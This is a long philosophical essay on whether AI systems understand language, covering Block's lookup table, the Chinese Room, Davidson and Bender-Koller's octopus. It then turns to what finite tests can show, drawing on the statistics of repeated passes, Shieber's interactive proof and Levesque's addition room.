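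Block also allows that intelligent beings may process information differently from humans. He imagines meeting other Martians, who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work by very different mechanisms from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. His version of the process view, which he calls psychologism, requires only that at least one kind of process can't produce intelligent behaviour, however good the results look.

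Someone might complain that Block is giving "intelligent" a new meaning by making it depend on internal processes. Block answers with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. People who watch only the boards will think Jones is brilliant, but they will change their minds when they learn his method, and they don't need a new concept of intelligence to do so. Similarly, a person who speaks only English could memorise Chinese replies without understanding them, and we don't need a new concept of understanding to say so.

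Block admits that he can't say much about what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may have to do with applying general principles. He argues that he doesn't need to say more, just as one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better definition. That is a fair defence of the counterexample, but it means his view offers little help in judging a listener that works neither like the table nor like a person.

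Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could require the system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on how the system works inside. He also describes a computer that mimics a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its search need not grow exponentially. He thinks the computer arguably isn't intelligent, but says his case is incomplete. It is a much weaker example than the lookup table, because the simulation at least models how one event in the person's head leads to another.

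### Ben-Yami's and McDermott's replies

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the example supports some version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside.

The reply is most plausible for the version of the machine that only types. The driver uses the words "north bridge" when she chooses a road, looks at a map or points out of the window, and the typing machine does none of these things. A behaviourist who counts these activities as part of speaking a language need not accept that the machine speaks one. But Block's robot does all of them, so the behaviourist has to find something that the robot would do differently.

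The robot can't reply once its table runs out, whereas the driver can go on. Block points out that people run out too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. One could reply that the driver would go on indefinitely if she never died or got bored and had unlimited memory. Block accepts that people probably do have this idealised capacity and that the table doesn't. But describing that capacity requires separating her language processing from her memory and motives, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to do.

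McDermott defends the table itself. He notes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, and thinks this is partly because they picture the wrong thing. He proposes three ground rules:

- The table must be exhaustive. A bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program doesn't count.
- Sentient beings must not have made the table by acting out all the possible responses.
- It must remain an open possibility that a computer model could account for the human mind, at least apart from conscious experience.

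Programmers often use automatic methods to make a program faster without changing its results. McDermott argues that such methods could turn a computer model of a mind into the table, which would be an "optimized" version of the model with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. Anyone who credits the model with understanding should therefore be ready to credit the table with it. He thinks people resist this because they compare a person with the simple program that looks up entries, when they should consider the whole table.

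He also shows that the table must store a time for every character of each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judges must not compare notes, or they might notice that they all got the same answers.

McDermott's rules are a useful reminder that a table covering every possible conversation doesn't support the idea that a few clever tricks can always fake intelligence. But the rule about sentient beings doesn't remove Block's objection, because Block says the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident.

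The step from the model to the table is also open to doubt. An optimised program gives the same results as the original but may work quite differently, and Block thinks that how it works is what matters. If the model answers the question about Thursday by relating permits to barriers, the table gives the same answer without relating them. One could say that the understanding took place while the computer was building the table, and that the table is only a record of it. McDermott gives a good reason to take the table seriously, but someone who already accepts the process view can consistently deny that it understands anything.

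### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no computer understands anything just by running a program, whether the program is a lookup table or works in some other way. He calls the opposite view "strong AI".

His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

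Searle then imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and to the people outside they look as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. But he understands only the English stories, and doesn't know what any of the Chinese means.

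The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The most common reply, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and characters, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that a certain character refers to hamburgers.

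According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, David Cole and others reply that this might put a second mind in the same head. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, report quite different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. If anything understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them doesn't rule out that something else does.

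This is a good objection to using the second step to reach the third. Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands, and he is right that the quality of the answers can't settle the matter when people dispute whether such tests are adequate. But his own example doesn't settle it either, because a man who memorises a program can't report on everything the program does, just as the driver can't report on what her brain does with a sentence.

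The systems reply doesn't commit anyone to saying that the lookup table understands. Block himself was among the first to make that reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. A person can hold that some programs would give a system understanding and that others, such as one that only looks up responses, would not.

In the robot reply, critics concede that a computer shut in a room would not know what "hamburger" means and suggest giving it a body. With cameras, microphones and arms, it could learn about hamburgers as a child does, by seeing and handling them. Searle thinks this only gives the man in the room more work. He imagines a ticker tape in the corner that prints digits, and a rulebook that tells the man how to use them. The digits come from a video camera, but the man doesn't know that, and they don't help him attach a meaning to any character. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that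 the right causal connections with the world might still give the symbols meaning. He thought that a connection that runs through a man following instructions may be the wrong kind, but that this doesn't show every connection would be.

Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that Searle's thought experiment owes much of its force to the picture of a man following a fixed rulebook that somebody else wrote. AI programs in 1980 worked rather like that, but modern systems learn from data, and what they learn can include structure that nobody wrote in. Kim concludes only that an intuition about the rulebook may not carry over to these systems, not that they understand. This weakens the intuition more than the argument, since Searle meant the argument to apply to any program.

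### Does understanding have to be conscious?

In 1980, Searle wrote about understanding and intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Manhattan. In 2010, he restated his conclusion as the claim that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who doesn't link understanding to consciousness could hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be conscious without understanding any language.

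A more direct case for a link comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994), which compares Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences of listening are very different. Most people can notice a similar difference with the sentence "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Reading it feels different when it suddenly makes sense, although the words haven't changed.

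The example shows that understanding often comes with an experience, but not that it consists in one. The experience can also mislead. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and has the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14, yet she answers "12". If this happened every time, and she always gave the right sum, most people would say she understood the questions and also had strange experiences.

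In *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*, Brogaard (2024) draws a distinction like Longworth's between understanding a sentence's fixed meaning and understanding what a speaker says with it on a particular occasion. She calls the latter utterance understanding and takes it to be conscious, or at least readily available to consciousness. She argues that experiences of what speakers say have a rational role in utterance understanding and are not just a by-product.

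The driver may take in the dispatcher's words while she is thinking about lunch, and notice only at the junction that she has turned south. She surely understood him. If she can recall what he said as soon as someone asks, it is "readily available" to her and her case fits Brogaard's description, but her case doesn't show that she had any special experience when he spoke.

Brogaard also discusses three cases that Dean Pettit uses against the view that understanding a word requires knowing what it means. In one, a visitor to Berlin asks an elderly man what "Krankenschwester" means. He correctly answers "nurse", but he gives that answer to every question. The visitor's belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge, yet she can now use and understand the word.

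In another case, scientists falsely persuade a woman that they have altered her brain and scrambled her grasp of nouns such as "mud" and "pasta". When Lucy asks for a glass of juice, it seems to the woman that Lucy wants juice, but she concludes that Lucy must want something else and doesn't bring the juice. Pettit holds that she still understands the word "juice", although she no longer believes that it means juice.

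Someone who thinks that understanding is conscious can say that the hearer's understanding survives in how the request seems to her. Pettit thinks that it survives as an ability. The hearer would fetch the juice as soon as she learned of the hoax, so her disposition to do so is masked. Both descriptions fit the case, but the case does show that neither a belief about the meaning nor the usual response is necessary for understanding on a given occasion.

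If understanding required conscious experience, behaviour could never settle whether someone understood. Philosophers describe "zombies", imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. A zombie driver would turn south, warn her colleague and insist that she had understood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, natural selection couldn't favour people who understand over zombies, since the two would do equally well.

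Searle replied to an earlier version of this worry that it concerns how we know about other minds, whereas he was asking what we attribute to them. He is right to separate evidence from constitution here, because understanding could depend on something that behaviour doesn't reveal. But that possibility isn't a reason to think that it does, and people readily say that a toddler or a dog has understood a few words without any view about what the experience was like. The case for requiring consciousness is therefore stronger for a full human grasp of what someone is saying than for understanding in general.

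### Words and the things they are about

Davidson thought the fault in the Turing Test was instead that the interrogator can't tell whose thought lies behind the answers. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he simplified the test so that the interrogator exchanges messages with a single object and has to decide whether it thinks, not whether it is a person. If the object's sentences are grammatical and its answers fit the questions, that can hardly be an accident, so the interrogator may conclude that some thought produced them. But the thought may be that of a programmer who understood English and gave the object the connections between words, but not those between words and things.

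We assume that the driver learned the word "bridge" as most people do, from speakers who used it to talk about bridges. The interrogator can't assume this about an object he knows only through a screen. He would need to watch it dealing with things that he can see too. Davidson therefore objected that the test shows too little of the object's behaviour and surroundings, not that it looks only at outward behaviour. He also thought that a speaker must have a history of interacting with other people and with things in the world.

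How much contact with things a person needs in order to understand a sentence seems to depend on the sentence. To understand which bridge the dispatcher means, the driver needs some link to that bridge, though a map or another person's word may be enough. It is much less clear what she would have to see or touch to understand "Seven is a prime number." So it may be that thinking about a particular bridge requires some connection to it, but that thinking in general does not require such connections.

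In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on forms cannot learn this relation.

Bender and Koller illustrated the point with an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps into the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It does well at small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult she has made for coconuts, it can get by with praise. But when a bear attacks her and she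 asks how to defend herself with some sticks, Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to send.

Language models can now give sensible answers to requests like that one. They have learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, including a good deal about bears and sticks. So the story is no longer a good guide to what a system trained on text will fail to do. Such a system's answers might still lack meaning for it even when they are right, but the story's prediction of wrong answers can't establish that.

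### Whether a language model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for that claim without relying on failures. They say that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something caught in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket or baseball bat and takes her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is false, because she was talking about an animal. If they are right, her intention helps to determine what her words meant, even though everyone else naturally interpreted them differently. They extend the point to all words, since any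 string of sounds or letters could have meant something else. If Sita says, "There is something in the boot," she might be using a British word for part of a car or a Canadian word for footwear, and only her intention determines which convention she is following.

These intentions need not be conscious or deliberate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for implicit intentions, which are connections between a speaker's internal representations and what she says. They argue that language models lack even these. A model breaks text into fragments that often don't match meaningful words, then learns to predict which fragment comes next. If it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict fragments. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what it produces.

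One of their supporting claims, that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat is meant, is too strong. The initial encoding is the same, but the models they discuss then adjust it according to the surrounding words. Whether the adjusted state represents the animal is a separate question, but on their own account of implicit intentions, evidence could help answer it. If such a state did represent the animal and led the model to write "bat", it would look very much like an implicit intention.

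Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can have meaning because of their history. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She is talking about Peano only because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. The text a model is trained on is likewise full of names with histories of use.

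Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as her source did. Kripke required this too. In his example, if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor when he uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that such an intention would have to be very lightweight, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

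Mandelkern and Linzen's reply is about what a model's words mean, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that the model understands them. If a roadside loudspeaker plays "The north bridge is closed until Friday," the words have their usual meaning and drivers would be right to rely on them, but the loudspeaker doesn't understand anything. Kim reports that Emma Borg drew a similar distinction in 2025. Borg holds that a model's outputs have real content because they belong to an existing practice of using language, but she distinguishes this from the model having thoughts about things in its own right.

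A reply that appeals to conceptual role bears more directly on understanding. On this view, a word has its meaning for someone because of its connections with her other words and thoughts. Understanding "bridge" mostly means connecting it with rivers, crossing, weight and detours. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models could learn many of these connections from text, since the way people use words reflects them. The account works well for terms like "and", "until" and "prime number". It also explains how a person blind from birth can understand a great deal about colours.

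It works less well for picking out particular things. Suppose all a model has learned from text is that a town has two bridges, called "north" and "south", and that each is an alternative to the other. That doesn't show which word goes with which bridge. More text helps, since "south" is also linked with warm countries and the midday sun. But a critic can reinterpret those words too, as Quine did with "rabbit", and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's internal codes are open to endless interpretations in the same way. The driver can settle the practical question by pointing at a bridge, which a system confined to text cannot do.

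### Images and tools

Many AI systems now accept photographs as well as text, and some can operate other software or machines. For these systems, the premise that they have learned only from words is false. A photograph of a bat is caused by a particular bat, so a system trained on such photographs has at least an indirect connection with bats.

Tools matter more for Davidson's purposes. If a system could read a live traffic camera and book a route for a van, an interrogator could ask it which bridge is closed and compare its answer with the camera picture. He could also watch it book the southern route, then open the barrier at the north bridge and see whether it changes the booking. He would be observing how its words connect with things he can see for himself, which a typed conversation doesn't allow. An old photograph of the bridge would be less useful, because nothing the system did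 would change it.

Images and tools weaken the complaint that the system's words have no connection with the world, and they let an observer check for such connections. But the other objections remain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that images, like text, have to become numerical codes before a model can process them, so much of what they say about text could also apply to images. Searle would compare the camera to the ticker tape. Block's table could also include camera pictures and routes.

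### A listener with every right disposition

Suppose the delivery company puts an AI system in charge of the van, with cameras, a voice and control of the steering. The system has every disposition the driver had on Tuesday morning. It turns south, warns the colleague, changes its answer when it hears about the permit, and asks for an explanation when it sees a lorry on the closed bridge.

In a passage that Block quotes, Dummett says that a robot which behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a person to know the language, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block's verdict would depend on how the robot produces its responses. He would say that it has no intelligence if it looks up each response in a store. But if it works out its responses by applying general principles to what it has heard, his argument gives no reason to deny it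 intelligence, however unlike a human brain it may be.

Searle considered a robot with a computer in its head that simulates a brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he agreed that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to the robot as long as we didn't know how it worked. He thought we would take this back once we learned that it was a computer manipulating symbols by their shapes. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, but doesn't share Searle's view of programs, would have to leave the question open, because nothing the robot did could settle it.

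Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask whether a system's internal states represent bridges and cause it to say what it does. If so, the system has something close to the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

The description includes much of what Davidson asked for, since a system with all these dispositions can point out the right bridge and notice when it opens, but he would also have asked about its past. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by chance, into an exact replica of him. The replica goes home, greets his friends and starts writing articles, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson held that the replica doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them in dealings with the things they are about. By that standard, a system that left the factory with all the driver's dispositions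 but no such history wouldn't understand the dispatcher on its first morning, even though it drove straight to the south bridge.

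## What a finite number of answers can show

The delivery company has to find out whether its new system has all the driver's dispositions by telling it things, asking it questions and watching what it does. Suppose the company's examiners ask 300 questions about closed bridges, and the system answers every one sensibly. If understanding is an open-ended set of dispositions, then to count as understanding, the system must also be ready for countless questions that the examiners never asked.

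Being unable to test such a set of dispositions completely does not by itself make it unverifiable, since nobody has tested even the simplest dispositions completely. Most sugar cubes have never been near water, yet nobody doubts that they are soluble. People can safely infer from one cube to the next because sugar cubes are much alike. It is less obvious what a right answer about crossing on Thursday shows about how the system would handle an expired permit.

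### Descartes and Turing

René Descartes thought there were two ways to tell a machine from a human being, which he gives in a passage of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. First, a machine might utter words, but it could never give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest people can. Second, it might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it wasn't acting from understanding. He argued that reason works in all kinds of situations, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action. He thought it impossible for all practical purposes that a machine could have enough of these arrangements to cope with everything in life.

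Descartes was looking for failures and was confident they would come. He doesn't say how many good answers should persuade us that no bad one will follow.

Alan Turing's 1950 test instead measures how often a machine succeeds in passing for a person. The interrogator knows that one of the two parties is a machine, and the person tries to help the interrogator identify it. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, checking a prediction like this takes a fairly large number of conversations, and a machine that did so well would give us at least a prima facie reason to call it intelligent, meaning one that further evidence could overturn.

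Turing avoided defining what his test tested for. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which he said that, if pressed for a definition of thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

### The judge in place of a list

According to Block, the test uses a judge in place of a description of sensible behaviour, which nobody can write. This makes the test circular as a definition of intelligence, but the circularity does no harm when the aim is to gather evidence. A dispatcher can tell that "Yes, if the permit's still good" is a sensible answer without being able to define "sensible", just as most people can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rules of grammar.

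The judge also chooses the questions, however, and she can do either job badly. She might reject an intelligent machine because its answers have what Block calls a "machinish" style, or she might never ask anything difficult. When someone typed "I know everybody laughed at me" into Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, it picked out the word "everybody" and asked, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" A real psychiatrist might have asked the same thing. According to Block, the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. People who just talked about their troubles were less likely to expose it.

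Even a clever judge can't ask everything she could have asked, so no test can cover the whole capacity that Block's definition requires.

### Sloman's objection

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman imagined a programmer who anticipates all the examiners' questions and stores an answer to each. The machine passes their tests but may produce "nasty surprises" later. Sloman argued that no finite set of tests can establish that a machine has the powers needed to pass a wider range. Indefinitely many statements about what would happen if someone asked a different question are true of a person but false of this machine. He thought less rigid programs had the same weakness to a lesser degree, and that the AI programs of his day made this painfully evident.

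Sloman's table has replies only to what its programmer anticipated, whereas Block's would never surprise the judge during the hour-long test. This limitation is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine.

Sloman concluded that we need to know how a machine succeeds before we credit it with understanding. He borrowed Dennett's term "design stance" for this approach, in which we consider how a thing works as well as what it does. He wrote that there must be a reliable basis for assuming that the machine can show understanding in an open-ended range of situations, including some its programmer didn't anticipate.

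He is right that the tests prove nothing about the untested cases. But the dispatcher reasonably relies on the driver without knowing how her brain produces her answers. So either people trust one another much too readily, or there is a reliable basis for trust that doesn't require knowing the design, possibly a statistical one.

### Three hundred passes

Suppose that the system would fail a proportion p of the questions in some large pool, and that the examiners draw n questions from the pool at random. The chance that it passes all of them is

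(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. Statisticians often ask which failure rate would make the run as unlikely as one in twenty, and use that rate as an upper bound. For 300 passes and no failures, the bound is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

| Passes, with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
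|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about thirty passes, three divided by the number of passes gives nearly the same bound. The bound never reaches zero. A system that fails one question in a thousand would still pass 300 in a row about three times in four.

The bound means that a system with a failure rate above 1 per cent would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing everything. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on how likely a low failure rate was before the test.

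The formula doesn't include the size of the pool, so three hundred questions drawn at random are as informative about an endless supply of questions as about a supply of a hundred thousand. An unlimited number of possible questions therefore doesn't by itself stop a test from showing that failures are rare.

### Drawing from the situations that matter

The calculation assumes that the examiners draw their questions at random from the situations in which people will rely on the system. They would need a pool of such situations, with each kind represented in proportion to how much it matters, and nobody can write out a complete one. In practice, examiners use the questions that occur to them, so the 1 per cent bound applies, at best, to questions of that sort. If none of the examiners thinks of permits, the company can't use the bound to judge how the system handles them.

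The company could instead record everything that dispatchers and customers say to its drivers for a year, and draw the test from that. This is an improvement because nobody has to anticipate what will be said, but the bound then covers only conversations like that year's. It may not hold when the river floods or after the town introduces a new kind of permit. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) makes a related point about the values of language models. Zare argues that answers evaluators approve of are not enough to show that a model has stable dispositions, and asks for evidence that these persist when circumstances and incentives change.

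Random questions can miss faults in rare situations even when the pool is good. Suppose that one question in 200 involves a permit and the system gets every one of these wrong. Its failure rate is half a per cent, which is within the bound, and it has about a 22 per cent chance of passing 300 random questions. An examiner who suspected a weakness with permits would have found it with a single question. Deliberately chosen questions are better at finding a particular fault, but they don't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

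The questions must also be independent of one another. Three hundred rewordings of "Can I cross on Thursday?" are not much better than one.

### Shieber's interactive proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) draws a more confident conclusion from similar statistics. In an interactive proof, a method from computer science, one party convinces another of something by answering repeated questions, and both can calculate the chance of error.

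In one example, Peter claims that two large diagrams of dots joined by lines have different structures, so that nobody could turn one into the other by moving the dots around. Checking this directly would take Victoria far too long, so she secretly picks one of the diagrams, moves its dots until it is unrecognisable, and asks Peter which one it was. He can work it out if the structures are different, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he will be wrong about half the time. A guesser's chance of getting twenty rounds right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With more rounds, Victoria can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

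Shieber applies this reasoning to conversation. He suggests, for the sake of argument, that a machine has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. He doesn't require perfection, since people don't always reply sensibly either. A judge then samples k conversations at random and passes the machine if it does well in three quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity would pass is less than

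e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. If half seems too low a standard, the judge can raise it and hold more conversations.

These figures again assume that the judge draws her conversations uniformly and independently, as Shieber says in a note. He adds that a real judge would choose each new test in light of the earlier ones, which could in theory reduce the errors much further. But if the judge drew uniformly from everything a person could type, nearly all of it would be gibberish, and a machine that always replied "Sorry, I don't follow" would do very well. She has to draw from conversations that make sense and that people might have, which brings back the problem of the pool. The figure of 1 in 10²⁷ shows that luck does not plausibly explain a long run of good conversations, but it should not be taken as an estimate of the chance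 that the judge has overlooked some kind of question.

Shieber also points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. If Victoria showed someone a record of her twenty rounds with Peter, that person couldn't tell whether the two had agreed on the answers beforehand. Similarly, a company could choose topics its system handles well and publish 300 faultless conversations. Readers would learn little from these about what else the system can do, but they could learn a good deal by asking it their own questions.

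### Twenty ten-digit numbers

Even if a judge draws her questions well, the machine might be looking up its answers. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque tests this idea on a task much simpler than conversation. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he hands back the totals.

The first book is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty, where the reader finds the total. A person who used this book, or who had somehow memorised it, would give all the right answers without adding. The number of entries is

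(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰.

Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals for a complete table. A partial table with 10²⁰ entries, which he thought was about the most anyone could build, would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of including a randomly chosen list.

The second book is a pamphlet containing a table of the sums of any two digits and four short procedures for using it. Following the procedures, the person works through the columns from right to left, adding the twenty digits in each and carrying what is left over to the next. Levesque says that a person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition.

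Whether looking up answers is practical depends on the size of the task. A table for the sum of two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries and is barely possible to build. Someone who used it to answer in one step wouldn't be adding. But if they used it repeatedly to work through a list of twenty numbers, carrying as they went, Levesque would say they were adding in an unusual way, in base ten billion instead of base ten.

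### How long a table could keep up a conversation

Shieber does a similar calculation for conversation. He needs to know how quickly the number of possible conversations grows and how much information the universe could hold.

For the first, he uses Claude Shannon's 1951 work on written English, which suggests that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. Each further character therefore about doubles the number of things a person is likely to have typed. After n characters there are about 2ⁿ possibilities, and the table needs at least one bit of storage for each.

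For the second, he supposes that every cube of space with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres could store one bit. Quantum theory gives no way to store information at a smaller scale. That makes 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The table outgrows the universe when

2ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰, so n = 200 ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≈ 664 characters.

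This takes about 40 seconds at five characters to a word and 200 words a minute. Shieber also gives two lower estimates of the universe's capacity and a much higher one in case physicists are badly wrong.

| Bits the universe could store | Basis | Characters | Time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | Seth Lloyd's count of distinct quantum states | 299 | 18 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰ | The holographic principle, which limits information by surface area | 399 | 24 seconds |
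| 10²⁰⁰ | One bit in every smallest cube, rounded up | 664 | 40 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ | An error of a thousand orders of magnitude | 3,986 | 4 minutes |

The times vary so little because every extra character doubles the table. For the same reason, leaving entries out hardly helps. A table that covers only half the conversations lasts one character longer, and a table that covers one in a million lasts about twenty characters longer but fails in nearly every conversation a judge might try.

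Shieber (2014) later recalculates the limit with more recent figures in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* and gets 36.6 seconds. He then accounts for the speed of light, because a table as big as the universe would take billions of years to return some of its answers. Keeping the whole table close enough to reply in time lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. If the table lies within a mile of the judge and holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. In that time the dispatcher could say, "The north bridge is closed until Friday. Can you cross on Thursday if you have a permit?"

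These estimates are rough, but they would have to be enormously wrong for an exhaustive table to sustain an hour of unrestricted conversation. A table can be enough when the questions are restricted or known in advance. If a system only has to say whether each of twelve bridges is open on each day of the week, 84 entries are enough. If it has seen the 300 test questions beforehand, 300 entries are enough.

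None of this affects Block's argument about what intelligence is. As Pruss (2024) says of a similar table, we obviously couldn't build it, but the argument doesn't require that we could. Shieber accepts this and denies only that the possibility of an exhaustive table is a reason to doubt the intelligence of an actual machine that has passed the test.

### Short programs that fail elsewhere

Levesque thinks his room shows something stronger. Since nobody can look up the totals, the only way to produce them is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He would call any such procedure addition. Producing good Chinese conversation is much more complicated than adding twenty numbers, so he finds it ludicrous to suppose that a trick could do it.

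His pamphlet also shows that a small machine isn't confined to a small number of tasks, since the same few procedures deal with all 10²⁰⁰ lists. This corrects Descartes, who thought that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each situation, though he was right that a machine built that way would be impossibly large.

However, Levesque's argument starts from a room that gets every total right, and no test can establish that a room does. Somebody could add one line to the pamphlet: "If 7777777777 is on the list, answer 5." This is the trick of Kripke's quus, and it makes the pamphlet only slightly longer. A randomly chosen list has about one chance in 500 million of containing that number, so testing the room on a thousand random lists would almost certainly not reveal the extra line. The line would be harmless for most purposes, but it would make the pamphlet useless to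 a company that entered 7777777777 in its accounts every day.

Nobody would seriously add a line like that, but programs can easily be right about most cases for a reason that doesn't extend to the others. A system might answer questions about bridges correctly by using the last date anyone mentioned. It would handle "closed until Friday" well but go wrong if the dispatcher added that he had said the same thing last Monday. Calculations about storage can't rule out such a program, because it takes up almost no room. Levesque argues that every program which gives the tested answers for addition must be doing the same thing underneath. That is hard to argue for conversation, because we don't know the correct answer in every case, as we do for addition, and have only a judge's verdict on the cases she has seen.

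Sloman's advice works well for the pamphlet. Someone who reads its four procedures can see that they give the right total for every list, which no number of correct totals could show. She would also notice the extra line at once. People would have little need for tests if they could read every system this easily.

### Proof, evidence and other people

James Moor argued in 1976 that the Turing Test should count as a source of good inductive evidence rather than a proof. According to Shieber, Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that the evidence is really explanatory, since we credit the machine with intelligence because that would best explain its answers. Stalker thought a better explanation was that the machine is following a computational procedure. But this competes with the first explanation only if following a procedure can't be a way of thinking, which is what people disagree about. The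 driver's brain also follows some process when she works out what to do about the bridge. A more serious rival explanation is that the system follows a procedure that gives the right answers only to the kinds of question the examiners asked.

Shieber doubts that anyone can judge, without assuming the answer, whether intelligence or lookup better explains a system's replies. His own calculation rules out lookup for any long conversation in which the judge was free to ask anything. A long and varied series of good answers is therefore strong evidence, because it makes luck and exhaustive tables too unlikely to take seriously and limits how often the system is likely to fail on questions like those in the test. The system may still use a procedure that fails on other kinds of question, and examiners can reduce that possibility only by trying more kinds.

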